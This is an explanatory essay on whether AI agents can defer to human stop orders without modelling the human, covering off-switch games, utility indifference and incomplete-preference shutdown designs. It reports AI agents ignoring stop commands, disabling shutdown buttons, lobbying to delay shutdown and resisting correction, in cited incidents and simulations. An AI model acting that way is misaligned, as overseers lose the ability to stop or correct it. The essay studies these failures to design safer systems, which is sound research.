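# Can an AI Defer to Human Authority Without Simulating the Human's Point of View?

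## What it means to defer without simulating

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. People who run agents expect to be able to stop them. Research on deference is about how to build agents that stop when told to and accept other corrections, even when they calculate that carrying on would be better. Some of this research concerns how much the agent has to know about the person giving the order.

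Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one, and halfway through the operator types "stop". The agent estimates that stopping now will leave the records split across two systems, that finishing would take four minutes, and that the operator has probably misread a warning on her screen. If it stops even though it judges the order to be a mistake, it defers to her. To do this reliably, the agent may need to work out what she believes and wants, so that it understands the point of her order. Or it may be enough for the agent to follow a rule to stop whenever she types "stop", without considering her reasons.

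Many failures to stop have a more mundane cause. In February 2026 Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox had tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction to seek approval during context compaction, the step in which a system shortens its record of a long session. In a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Better memory and a better stop channel would do much to prevent a failure like that, but they would not help with the database agent, which has received the order and has a calculation that weighs against obeying it.

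### Principal, deference, corrigibility

The operator is the agent's principal, the person or body whose decisions the designers want the agent to treat as final. Deployed systems usually have several principals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, describes a "Chain of Command" that assigns an authority level to each instruction, whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats the principal as a hierarchy with the power to revoke, narrow or override what an agent may do. Working out who holds authority mostly means checking records and authenticating identities, and an agent can verify a signature without knowing what the signer wants.

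Deference means letting the principal's decision settle what the AI does, even when the AI's own calculation favors something else. An agent that hears "stop", recalculates and stops only because it now agrees is not deferring, because it will carry on the first time the recalculation favors continuing.

Corrigibility is the wider property of accepting correction, modification and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people who do it. The standard statement comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

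1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, including when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

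The list is hard to satisfy because, by default, an agent has incentives to violate it. If programmers switch an agent that maximises some payoff U to a different payoff, less U will come about, so the agent has a reason to prevent the switch. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent is intelligent enough to realise that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

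Deference alone doesn't satisfy the ban on manipulation, because a machine could obey every order to halt that it receives after talking the operator out of giving most others. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) combines both demands in one definition, under which the agent follows a human overseer's instructions and does not inappropriately influence the overseer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) keeps close to the demand about shutdown alone, but replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request". It also drops a condition, common in this literature, that the agent must not cause its own shutdown, since an agent about to do great harm might rightly encourage people to switch it off. The change from button to request matters because a sentence, unlike a button press, has to be interpreted.

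None of this guarantees good results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent, because a fully responsive assistant can carry out a harmful order and an assistant can be beneficial even while ignoring its owners.

In value learning, the AI infers what people want from their behaviour or words and then acts on the inferred wants. Its main formal model is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one payoff that only the human knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the principles behind it: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it begins uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. An agent built on those principles treats the operator's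 "stop" as evidence to weigh along with everything else it knows about her, whereas a deferring agent treats it as a decision. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws much the same distinction between a preference, which indicates what the principal tends to value, and a mandate, which records authority, scope, consent and accountability. The operator's right to halt the migration comes from her job, so she keeps it even when she would, on reflection, have preferred the migration finished.

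### How much of a person a machine can represent

A human model is any representation inside the AI of what a person wants, believes or will do. The term covers a wide range of representations, and much of the disagreement about whether deference "needs a human model" arises because people mean different things by it. The range can be divided into four ascending levels.

In the simplest case, a machine can defer to a human without representing the human at all. A migration script might check a flag before it copies each record and halt if the flag is on, with no representation of the operator. Soares and colleagues grant that it is straightforward to program simple agents to shut down at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, persuading the programmers not to press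 it, or building new agents that have no button.

At the next level up, the agent represents the person as a source of signals with a number attached, which may be a signal's probability. In the 2015 model of shutdown, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which and acts again. The agent represents the programmers only through p(o ; a₁), the probability of observing o after taking action a₁, which has no term for their wishes or beliefs.

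The number may instead measure how reliable the signal is. Suppose the database agent was 95% confident, before the order came, that finishing was right, and that this operator calls a halt in 90% of the cases where halting is right and in 10% of the cases where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, her order divides the odds in favour of finishing by nine, from 19 to 1 down to about 2.1 to 1, which leaves the agent 68% confident that it should finish. If the two possible errors are equally bad and the agent acts on its best estimate, it carries on, having taken her order into account without deferring to it.

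Value learning needs a third step, which is to represent the person's preferences together with a rule for how those preferences produce choices. The agent might notice that the operator has halted three earlier migrations while customers were online, and infer that she puts uninterrupted service above speed. This inference requires an assumption about how she chooses, for instance that she usually picks the option she prefers and errs more often when the options are close. Without such an assumption, her "stop" is equally consistent with wanting the job left half done and choosing correctly, or wanting it finished and misreading the screen. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that behaviour alone does not determine both what a person values and how rationally she pursues it, unless the designer adds normative assumptions. Part of the human model therefore comes from the designer's judgment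 rather than from the human. This part is significant because the robot's best action in an assistance game depends on the human's rationality as well as on the robot's own uncertainty.

Simulation is the richest kind of human model. It reproduces a person's reasoning step by step to see where it leads. The database agent would start with what the operator can see, add her belief that last night's backup failed, and follow her reasoning to the conclusion "stop". It could then repeat the simulation with the true premise, that the backup succeeded, and reach "carry on". This second run creates a problem because the agent now has a prediction of what a better-informed version of the operator would order, and it can obey that prediction instead of what she actually ordered.

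The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a related distinction in philosophy of mind, between two accounts of how people predict one another. The "theory-theory" holds that people rely on tacit psychological knowledge, roughly a set of generalisations about why others act as they do. The simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in 1986 and Alvin Goldman took up from 1989, holds that people use their own minds as the model. To predict a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what to do on that basis, and attributes the decision to the opponent.

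By that standard, some of what engineers would call simulation is really theory. Susan Hurley argued that a process that works like a computer simulation, using stored information about the thing simulated to generate outputs, is what the theory-theory describes. She held that true simulation reuses the simulator's own mechanisms. An AI whose decision-making is unlike a person's may have little to reuse. The difference is secondary for deference, because a machine that traces the operator's reasoning by either method reaches a verdict it could substitute for the operator's.

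### Having no model and not acting on one

The claim that a machine can defer while staying agnostic about its principal's mind can mean two things. The machine may have no model of that mind, or it may have a model, possibly a very good one, but its obedience does not depend on it. In the second case, the machine is like a bank clerk who knows a customer well enough to be sure that she will regret closing her account, but closes it because she asked. To test a machine for this sort of independence, one would keep the order the same, vary what the machine believes about the person who gave it, and see whether the response changes.

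An AI can defer to a person without simulating their point of view, and can simulate it without deferring, though people often conflate the two. Nor does the absence of simulation make an AI defer. The agent in the 2015 shutdown model knows nothing about its programmers except the chance that they will press the button, yet if it expects a higher payoff from running than from shutting down, it gains by lowering that chance.

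Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, by contrast, asks for deference from a system that has a model of humans. Claude answers people's requests, and it can hardly do so without representing something of what they want. The constitution ranks not undermining human oversight above being broadly ethical. *Being Broadly Safe*, its chapter on oversight, says that this does not mean "blind obedience"; Claude may disagree, so long as it does not actively undermine appropriately sanctioned people who tell it to stop. The constitution states what Anthropic wants, and how the models behave is an empirical question.

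Some formal work also separates obedience from knowledge of what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a construction and claims it works for any goal, including goals that do not mention what humans want. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when an agent should come under human oversight and does not try to learn the human's payoff.

A designer might want the machine to have no model of its operator because a machine that cannot predict her reactions would struggle to steer her. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives this as one reason to restrict an AI's models of minds. Another is "mindcrime", the worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a mind, and that running the model could wrong it.

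The case for keeping an AI's model of people but not making its obedience depend on that model is partly practical, since an assistant that knows nothing about people is of little use to them. The other reason is that the model may be wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but uncertain about what produces it. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it resists when people try to turn it off to stop the drugging. It treats their complaints only as data about which drug works better. The programmers' mistake is in how the agent interprets people, so they cannot correct it with orders that count only after the agent has interpreted them in that same way.

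Deferring without simulating the human's point of view has a drawback. As *The Veto Variable* reports, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by acting on those preferences than by following their literal instructions. How far a designer should separate deference from simulation depends largely on how often the model will be good and whether anyone could tell when it is not.

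### Four positions

Defenders of value learning hold that deference comes from learning what the human wants. In the off-switch game, for example, a machine unsure of the human's payoff has its own reason to let her decide whether it runs. Others would have the machine obey an authority signal, an observable act such as a button press or an authenticated message, regardless of what lies behind it. They would arrange payoffs or preferences so that the machine has no incentive to cause or prevent the signal. A more restrictive proposal keeps detailed models of human minds out of the machine, and its proponents accept that the machine will be worse at any task that depends on understanding people. Others propose that the machine should reason about itself as its programmers do from outside, as a flawed tool that is incomplete and perhaps wrongly built. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*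 presents this view as a possible simple core from which the other corrigible behaviours would follow.

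## Position one: deference comes from learning what the human wants

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel developed this position at the University of California, Berkeley. They start from the premise that most utility-maximising agents have an incentive to avoid shutdown. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. The exception is an agent whose goal is whatever the human wants, but which doesn't fully know what that is. If the human stops such an agent, it learns something about its goal.

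The argument rests on the three principles behind assistance games, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* credits to Russell. First, the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, so it has no separate goal that a shutdown would interfere with. Second, it starts out uncertain about those preferences, so it can't rule out that its plan is a mistake. Third, it learns about them from human behaviour, so it has to treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence of what the human wants.

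### A payoff that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned these ideas into a formal game. It was meant to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm watches a person act and infers the reward she is pursuing. The older method has two faults as a basis for assistance. A robot that watches someone make her morning coffee and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get coffee. The method also assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would alone, but a person who wants help will often slow down to show or explain something.

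In an assistance game, as they define it, a parameter θ represents what the human wants. The human observes θ and the robot doesn't, but both know the prior probability of each value. At every step, both choose an action, see each other's action and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted.

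Because the players share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without either behavior being specified in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items, after which the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. Suppose also that the robot expects her to act as if alone and starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she makes two paperclips, the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. She does better by making one item of each kind. This gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

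Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. Once it has updated that belief, it can discard the record of what the human did. But to make the update, it still needs an assumption about how people with different values of θ would act.

### Why an uncertain robot leaves the switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. The robot moves first and has three options. It can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

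Write U for what the plan is worth to the human, and count shutdown as 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's three options compare as follows:

- Acting at once yields U, whatever U turns out to be, so its expected value is E[U].
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields U if the human allows the plan and 0 if she stops it. A rational human allows it when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), with expected value E[max(U, 0)].

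Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, its average can't be smaller than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10.

| Robot's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected value |
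|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The human's veto is worth 4 to the robot because it removes a 0.4 chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The robot consults the human for the same reason a driller pays for a geological survey before sinking a well, except that the robot loses nothing by asking.

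The argument also works for a confident robot. If the probability that the plan is good rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The robot still waits, but the advantage of waiting has shrunk from 4 to 0.1, and at certainty it disappears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a noisy estimate of U and varied how far it trusted that estimate. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real quality of the evidence. A robot with too little confidence was easy to correct but not much use, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

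A robot can be uncertain about U even if it knows exactly what the human wants, because she may know a fact that it doesn't. For example, the agent migrating customer records might know that the operator puts uninterrupted service first but not that a large client is about to log on. It would then be unsure whether finishing the migration is worth anything to her, and it would gain from letting her decide.

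Before the human answers, the robot in this game defers to her by letting her decide, even though it estimates that acting is better by 2. Once she presses the switch, a robot that believes she is rational concludes that U was negative, so it is now agreeing with her rather than deferring. With a rational human, it therefore never has to accept a stop that it still believes is wrong. The database agent was in a harder position because its operator might have misread her screen.

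*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reconstructs the result as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to one without it. The messages are the human's choices between options, and the robot estimates her payoff by fitting a machine-learning model to those choices. The robot again stays under the supervision of a fully rational human. She also gains nothing by misreporting her preferences, as one would expect when both players want the same thing.

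### How little of the human the robot has to represent

In the worked example, the robot represents the probabilities that its plan is worth +10 or −10 to the human. It also represents how reliably she stops the plan if it is bad for her and lets it run otherwise. It does not represent what she believes, what she has noticed or how she makes up her mind.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this finding. The original paper assumed a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and a particular formula for human error. The later analysis allows any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. A designer would still have to determine those statistics for a real operator.

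Other forms of value learning require a much more detailed model of the human. Suppose a machine must do what its operator would approve of after long reflection, knowing all the relevant facts. It has to predict which facts would change her mind, which arguments she would accept and how her priorities would shift as she thought. Her past orders reveal little of this. The machine would need something close to a simulation of her reasoning, and could then follow its forecast instead of her order. The off-switch robot waits for her because it has no such forecast and can't work out the answer on its own.

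But a thin model can fail when a person has no switch to press and has to steer a robot by acting in the task itself. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a small building game. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. When each has one block left, shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

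The simpler robot assumes that the human chooses her move as if she were building alone. A human who wants A must then play at the side, and one who wants B is equally likely to play at the side or on top. A move at the side therefore doubles the robot's odds in favour of A. If the robot started with a 20% probability of A, the probability rises only to one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she plays on top instead, the robot plays at the side, which also completes B. A human who wants A can't get it whenever the starting probability of A is below one third, however rational the robot assumes she is.

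Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by giving the robot a richer model of the human, in which she considers how the simpler robot would respond to each of her moves. A human who thinks this way plays at the side when she wants A and on top when she wants B, so each move identifies one shape. If she is perfectly rational, a single move makes the robot certain of her goal. The robot must now represent a person who is herself representing a robot. This model is much richer than a link from payoff to choice, but it still doesn't describe her actual train of thought.

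They call the simpler robot incorrigible, meaning that the human can't get it to build what she wants. That is a narrower failure than resisting shutdown, and giving her a way to say "no, the other one" would fix it. Still, the example shows that a robot which takes direction from people's ordinary behaviour may need to model them more closely than one that only has to let them stop it.

### From toy games to working assistants

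For most of their history, assistance games have been tiny. To solve one exactly, the robot must plan over every belief it might hold about the human's goal, and the number of beliefs quickly becomes unmanageable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant in the game. The method also relaxed the assumption that she is rational. Even so, later games rarely had more than about ten possible goals.

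In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) attempted an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a version of the building game Minecraft, an assistant helps a player build a house from a plan that only the player can see, so it has to infer the plan from what the player does. Both gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each incorrect placement or removal.

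Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from reward by trial and error. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. It built 0% of the house, and only 7% after several fixes. One fix was to reward the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant that isn't rewarded for the player's work has an incentive to stop her from acting so that it can do the work itself. In an assistance game, the assistant and the player share the same reward, which removes that incentive.

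In the paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the player's next moves, and a separate search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to choose what to do. The trained assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks a simulated player had to place or break from 200 to 158.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicted what a player would do next, as a code-completion tool does, and another also learned to imitate an expert human helper. A more lifelike simulated player needed 245 actions when building alone. Each of these assistants saved four or five of those actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the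 human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed that when a player corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others that were wrong in the same way.

That behaviour follows the logic of the off-switch game, because the assistant treats a player's interference with its work as evidence about the goal. But the study measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would let a player shut it down. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual last stage in training a chatbot, which they considered hard to apply to the game in their study.

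Laidlaw and colleagues developed eight models of the human player and trained an assistant with each. Models that assumed players pursue their payoff almost optimally predicted real people badly and built much faster than people do. Models that imitated recordings of 18 games by five people predicted them well but built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning. The theorem links payoff to choice in a single line of mathematics, but an assistant that works with real players needs a fairly detailed account of how they behave.

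The same is true of assistance games played in language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to agents that can either act on an ambiguous request or ask about it first. Its method, REVOIR, keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user wants. To decide whether a question is worth asking, it picks one of the guesses, has a language model write the answer that such a user would give, and revises the weights. It then estimates how much better it could act with the new information, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and replying.

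In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards, because it inferred that a correction would often be as informative as a reply. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, tended to ask for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users in these experiments, so how well the method works with people is still unknown. The method also involves far more modelling than the off-switch game, since REVOIR predicts what the user will say before deciding whether to ask.

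*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) examines how well an assistant could do in principle in a game repeated over many rounds. The human's preferences can change between rounds, and the assistant sees her actions and the resulting reward but not her preferences. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion joint strategies. The paper's algorithms don't search through them all, but they still guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward from the best fixed joint strategy over a long enough run. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

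The 63% is a worst-case figure, so a particular assistant may do much better. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a learning algorithm of her own, which real users won't do. Together with AssistanceZero, the result suggests that assistance games can be solved only approximately, but well enough to be useful. Russell's argument for deference would then rest on a robot that only roughly maximises what the human wants.

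### Obedience without a reason

Defenders of this position argue against designs that make a machine obey a signal regardless of what it indicates about the human's wants. Suppose the robot whose plan is worth +10 or −10 is overseen not by a human but by a faulty switch that cuts the power at random half the time. The plan has an expected value of 2, so acting at once is worth 2, while waiting is worth only 1 because the plan goes ahead half the time. The robot therefore does better by disabling the switch. In general, if the plan goes ahead with probability p whatever its merits, waiting is worth p × E[U], which never exceeds the larger of E[U] and 0. The same reasoning applies when a human operates the switch but the robot sees no connection between her decision and the value of its plan, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch working.

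Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that adjusting the robot's payoffs so that it loses nothing by being stopped would, at best, make it indifferent, and that indifference is fragile. Suppose that keeping the switch in working order reduces the robot's payoff by 1. The uncertain robot still keeps the switch working, because 6 − 1 is more than 2. A robot that was exactly indifferent would get rid of the switch to avoid the same small loss.

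The uncertain robot would give up as much as 4 units to repair a broken switch, which is one of the things Soares and colleagues ask of a corrigible agent. If it builds a successor, it also has a reason to give that successor an off switch, because it wants what the human wants and is still unsure what that is. A robot that merely follows a rule of obedience has no reason of its own to pass the rule on.

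## Position two: the machine obeys a signal, whatever lies behind it

Some designs treat the principal's command as a physical event with fixed consequences. The machine stops when someone presses the button or a message with the right signature arrives, whatever it believes about the person who sent the signal. Like the Berkeley group's work, these designs start from the premise that a machine with a goal usually gains by avoiding shutdown. They are meant to remove that gain by changing the machine's payoffs or preferences, without teaching it what people want.

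The main argument for this approach is that the machine doesn't have to interpret people, so it can't misinterpret them. In the example of the agent that drugs people to satisfy them, the programmers' complaints had no effect because the agent treated them as data about drugs. If the programmers had had a button whose effect did not depend on the agent's theory of satisfaction, the theory would have been just as wrong, but they could have stopped the agent and corrected it.

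A fixed signal also prevents the machine from reinterpreting an order. The agent migrating customer records may correctly predict that the operator would say "carry on" if she knew the backup had succeeded. If "stop" works like a circuit breaker, the agent halts regardless of that prediction, and a more accurate model of her would not weaken her control.

This approach also doesn't require value learning to succeed first. Rubi Hudson points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the off-switch result holds only for a robot that is already trying to satisfy human preferences, and that building such a robot is a hard open problem. A stop signal that works with any goal would protect people from a robot with the wrong goal. Designers could also combine the two approaches. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, suggests adding a signal-based stop to agents that learn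 from human feedback, as an emergency brake in case the learning goes badly wrong.

The machine still has to check that a signal is genuine, and even a genuine signal can serve a bad purpose. Hudson warns that people could use the correction channel to turn an AI from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests, so it matters a great deal who has access to the channel.

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button, in addition to their four general demands:

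1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The five conditions leave out one of the general demands, that the agent should tend to repair broken safety measures. Several of the designs below fail to meet it.

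### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, developed it in 2015. Indifference gives the agent extra utility exactly equal to what it would lose by being shut down.

Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 100 if it keeps working and 10 if it shuts down, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 55 on average and disabling it is worth 100, so the agent would give up as much as 45 to disable it. The designer adds a correction of 90 to the shutdown payoff. Both outcomes are now worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the button or by pressing it. With a correction of only 60, the agent would still prefer to keep running, and with 120 it would try to get itself shut down.

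Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory to show how precisely its rewards must be set to stop it from trying to influence the signal. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides that petrol cars should go and presses a button, after which the agent loses 2 for each new petrol car. In any step, the agent can give up a tenth of its production to lobby for an earlier or later press. It lobbied for a delay in every run in which it had any lobbying power. Holtman then changed the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a delay, at 2 it stopped lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

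A designer can't expect to guess such a number in advance. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the correction itself when someone presses the button:

correction = (expected value of continuing under the old payoffs) − (expected value of continuing under the new ones)

In the first example, this is 100 − 10 = 90. With this kind of correction, the factory agent did no lobbying at any level of lobbying power that Holtman reports for it.

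The agent calculates both values from its own payoffs and its forecast of the world. The forecast includes people, but Holtman's model represents them, like the weather or a falling apple, as processes that make some future states more likely than others. The correction doesn't refer to what people believe or want.

Indifference meets condition 1 because the correction is already fixed when the agent acts after the press, so it doesn't change which action is best. The agent pursues its normal goal before the press, as condition 5 requires. It meets conditions 2 and 3 as long as it has no separate incentive to have the button pressed or disabled.

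The flaw is that the agent has no incentive to repair a broken button. Suppose it gets a utility of 100 whether or not anyone presses a working button, and also gets 100 if the button stays broken. If a repair would use up 1 unit of utility, the agent would end up with 99, so it leaves the button broken. It also has no incentive to maintain its other shutdown machinery, and Soares and colleagues concluded that the designs they considered fail condition 4.

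Holtman argues that part of this conclusion comes from how the 2015 paper modelled the agent. In that model, the agent's payoff function sits outside the simulated world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the function inside the world, where the agent or something else can alter it. An agent that judges the future by its current payoff function will then usually avoid creating a successor with a different one, because the successor would do worse by the current one. This also protects the shutdown behaviour, which is part of the payoff function. In the factory, the agent refused changes to its payoffs that would affect what it built but was willing to accept others. Holtman claims that his full design meets all five conditions in a large class of possible worlds.

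Outside that class, the protection can fail. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offered the factory agent extra petrol cars if it gave up its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the payoff function, and the agent refused offers of up to 5,000 cars. But with a very large penalty, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and an attacker could extort cars from it with a barely credible threat.

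Protecting the payoff function does not protect the button either. The agent left the button alone when disabling it lowered production in that step by 1%, but was ready to disable it when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman's remedy is to build the button so that tampering with it always uses up resources. This gives the agent a reason to leave a working button alone, but not to repair a broken one.

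Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a related problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). If an operator stops a robot every time it goes outdoors, the robot may learn to stay indoors, because the interruptions reduce the reward it gets outside. A safely interruptible agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. Hudson describes their solution as a corrigible policy rather than a corrigible reward. The agent pursues its original goal until it receives the signal, and then does what the signal requires. It needs no representation of the person who interrupts it. But according to Hudson, the approach works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signal. The theory does not cover an agent that can recognise the wire carrying the signal and work out what would happen if it cut the wire.

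### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Indifference depends on an exact tie, and a gain of 1 on either side breaks it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the agent gaps in its preferences instead. His argument starts with a theorem about when agents interfere with their shutdown buttons.

In the theorem, an agent can make a button press less likely, leave the button alone, or make a press more likely. Thorstad lists six assumptions that Thornley makes about it:

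- It ranks any two options the same way regardless of what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- It doesn't mind when probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and reasoning backwards from them.
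- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what results.

Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers an outcome it expects without a button press to one it expects with a press, it will reliably act to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause the press. An agent that has any preference between these outcomes will therefore tend to violate condition 2 or condition 3.

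Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. An order can change an agent's preferences because it is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to disobeying it. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on the agent interpreting the order correctly or caring about the person who gave it, and a design that obeys a signal is supposed to work without either.

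None of the six assumptions requires the agent to rank every pair of outcomes, even as equal, and Thornley's proposal uses that freedom. Under his rule, "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), the agent ranks two possible runs only if they last equally long. It prefers a ten-minute run that earns 11 to a ten-minute run that earns 10, but it has no preference between either of them and an hour-long run that earns 100.

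This gap is more robust than a tie. If the agent were exactly indifferent between earning 10 in ten minutes and 100 in an hour, raising the short run's payoff to 11 would make it prefer the short run. With a gap, it still has no preference after the increase. Now suppose it could give up 1 to change its chance of being shut down. Short runs would then earn 9 instead of 10, and long runs 99 instead of 100. The agent would earn less whatever the length of the run, so it declines. For the same reason, it doesn't give up any payoff to repair a broken shutdown button.

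To follow the rule, the agent has to represent how long its possible runs would last. A person who might shut it down affects that forecast only by making some lengths more likely, so the agent doesn't need to represent her reasons.

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit an agent that has them. The agent might start with a short run worth 11, swap it for a long run because it has no preference between them, and then swap the long run for a short run worth 10, ending up worse off than it started. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up the short run worth 11, it would refuse the one worth 10. Its choices would then depend on its history, which is unusual in an ideal decision-maker, but Thornley sees no reason why designers couldn't build such an agent.

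Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. As Thorstad describes the experiments, an agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays its shutdown. One of their two measures, Neutrality, checks whether the agent favours one length of run over another:

Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

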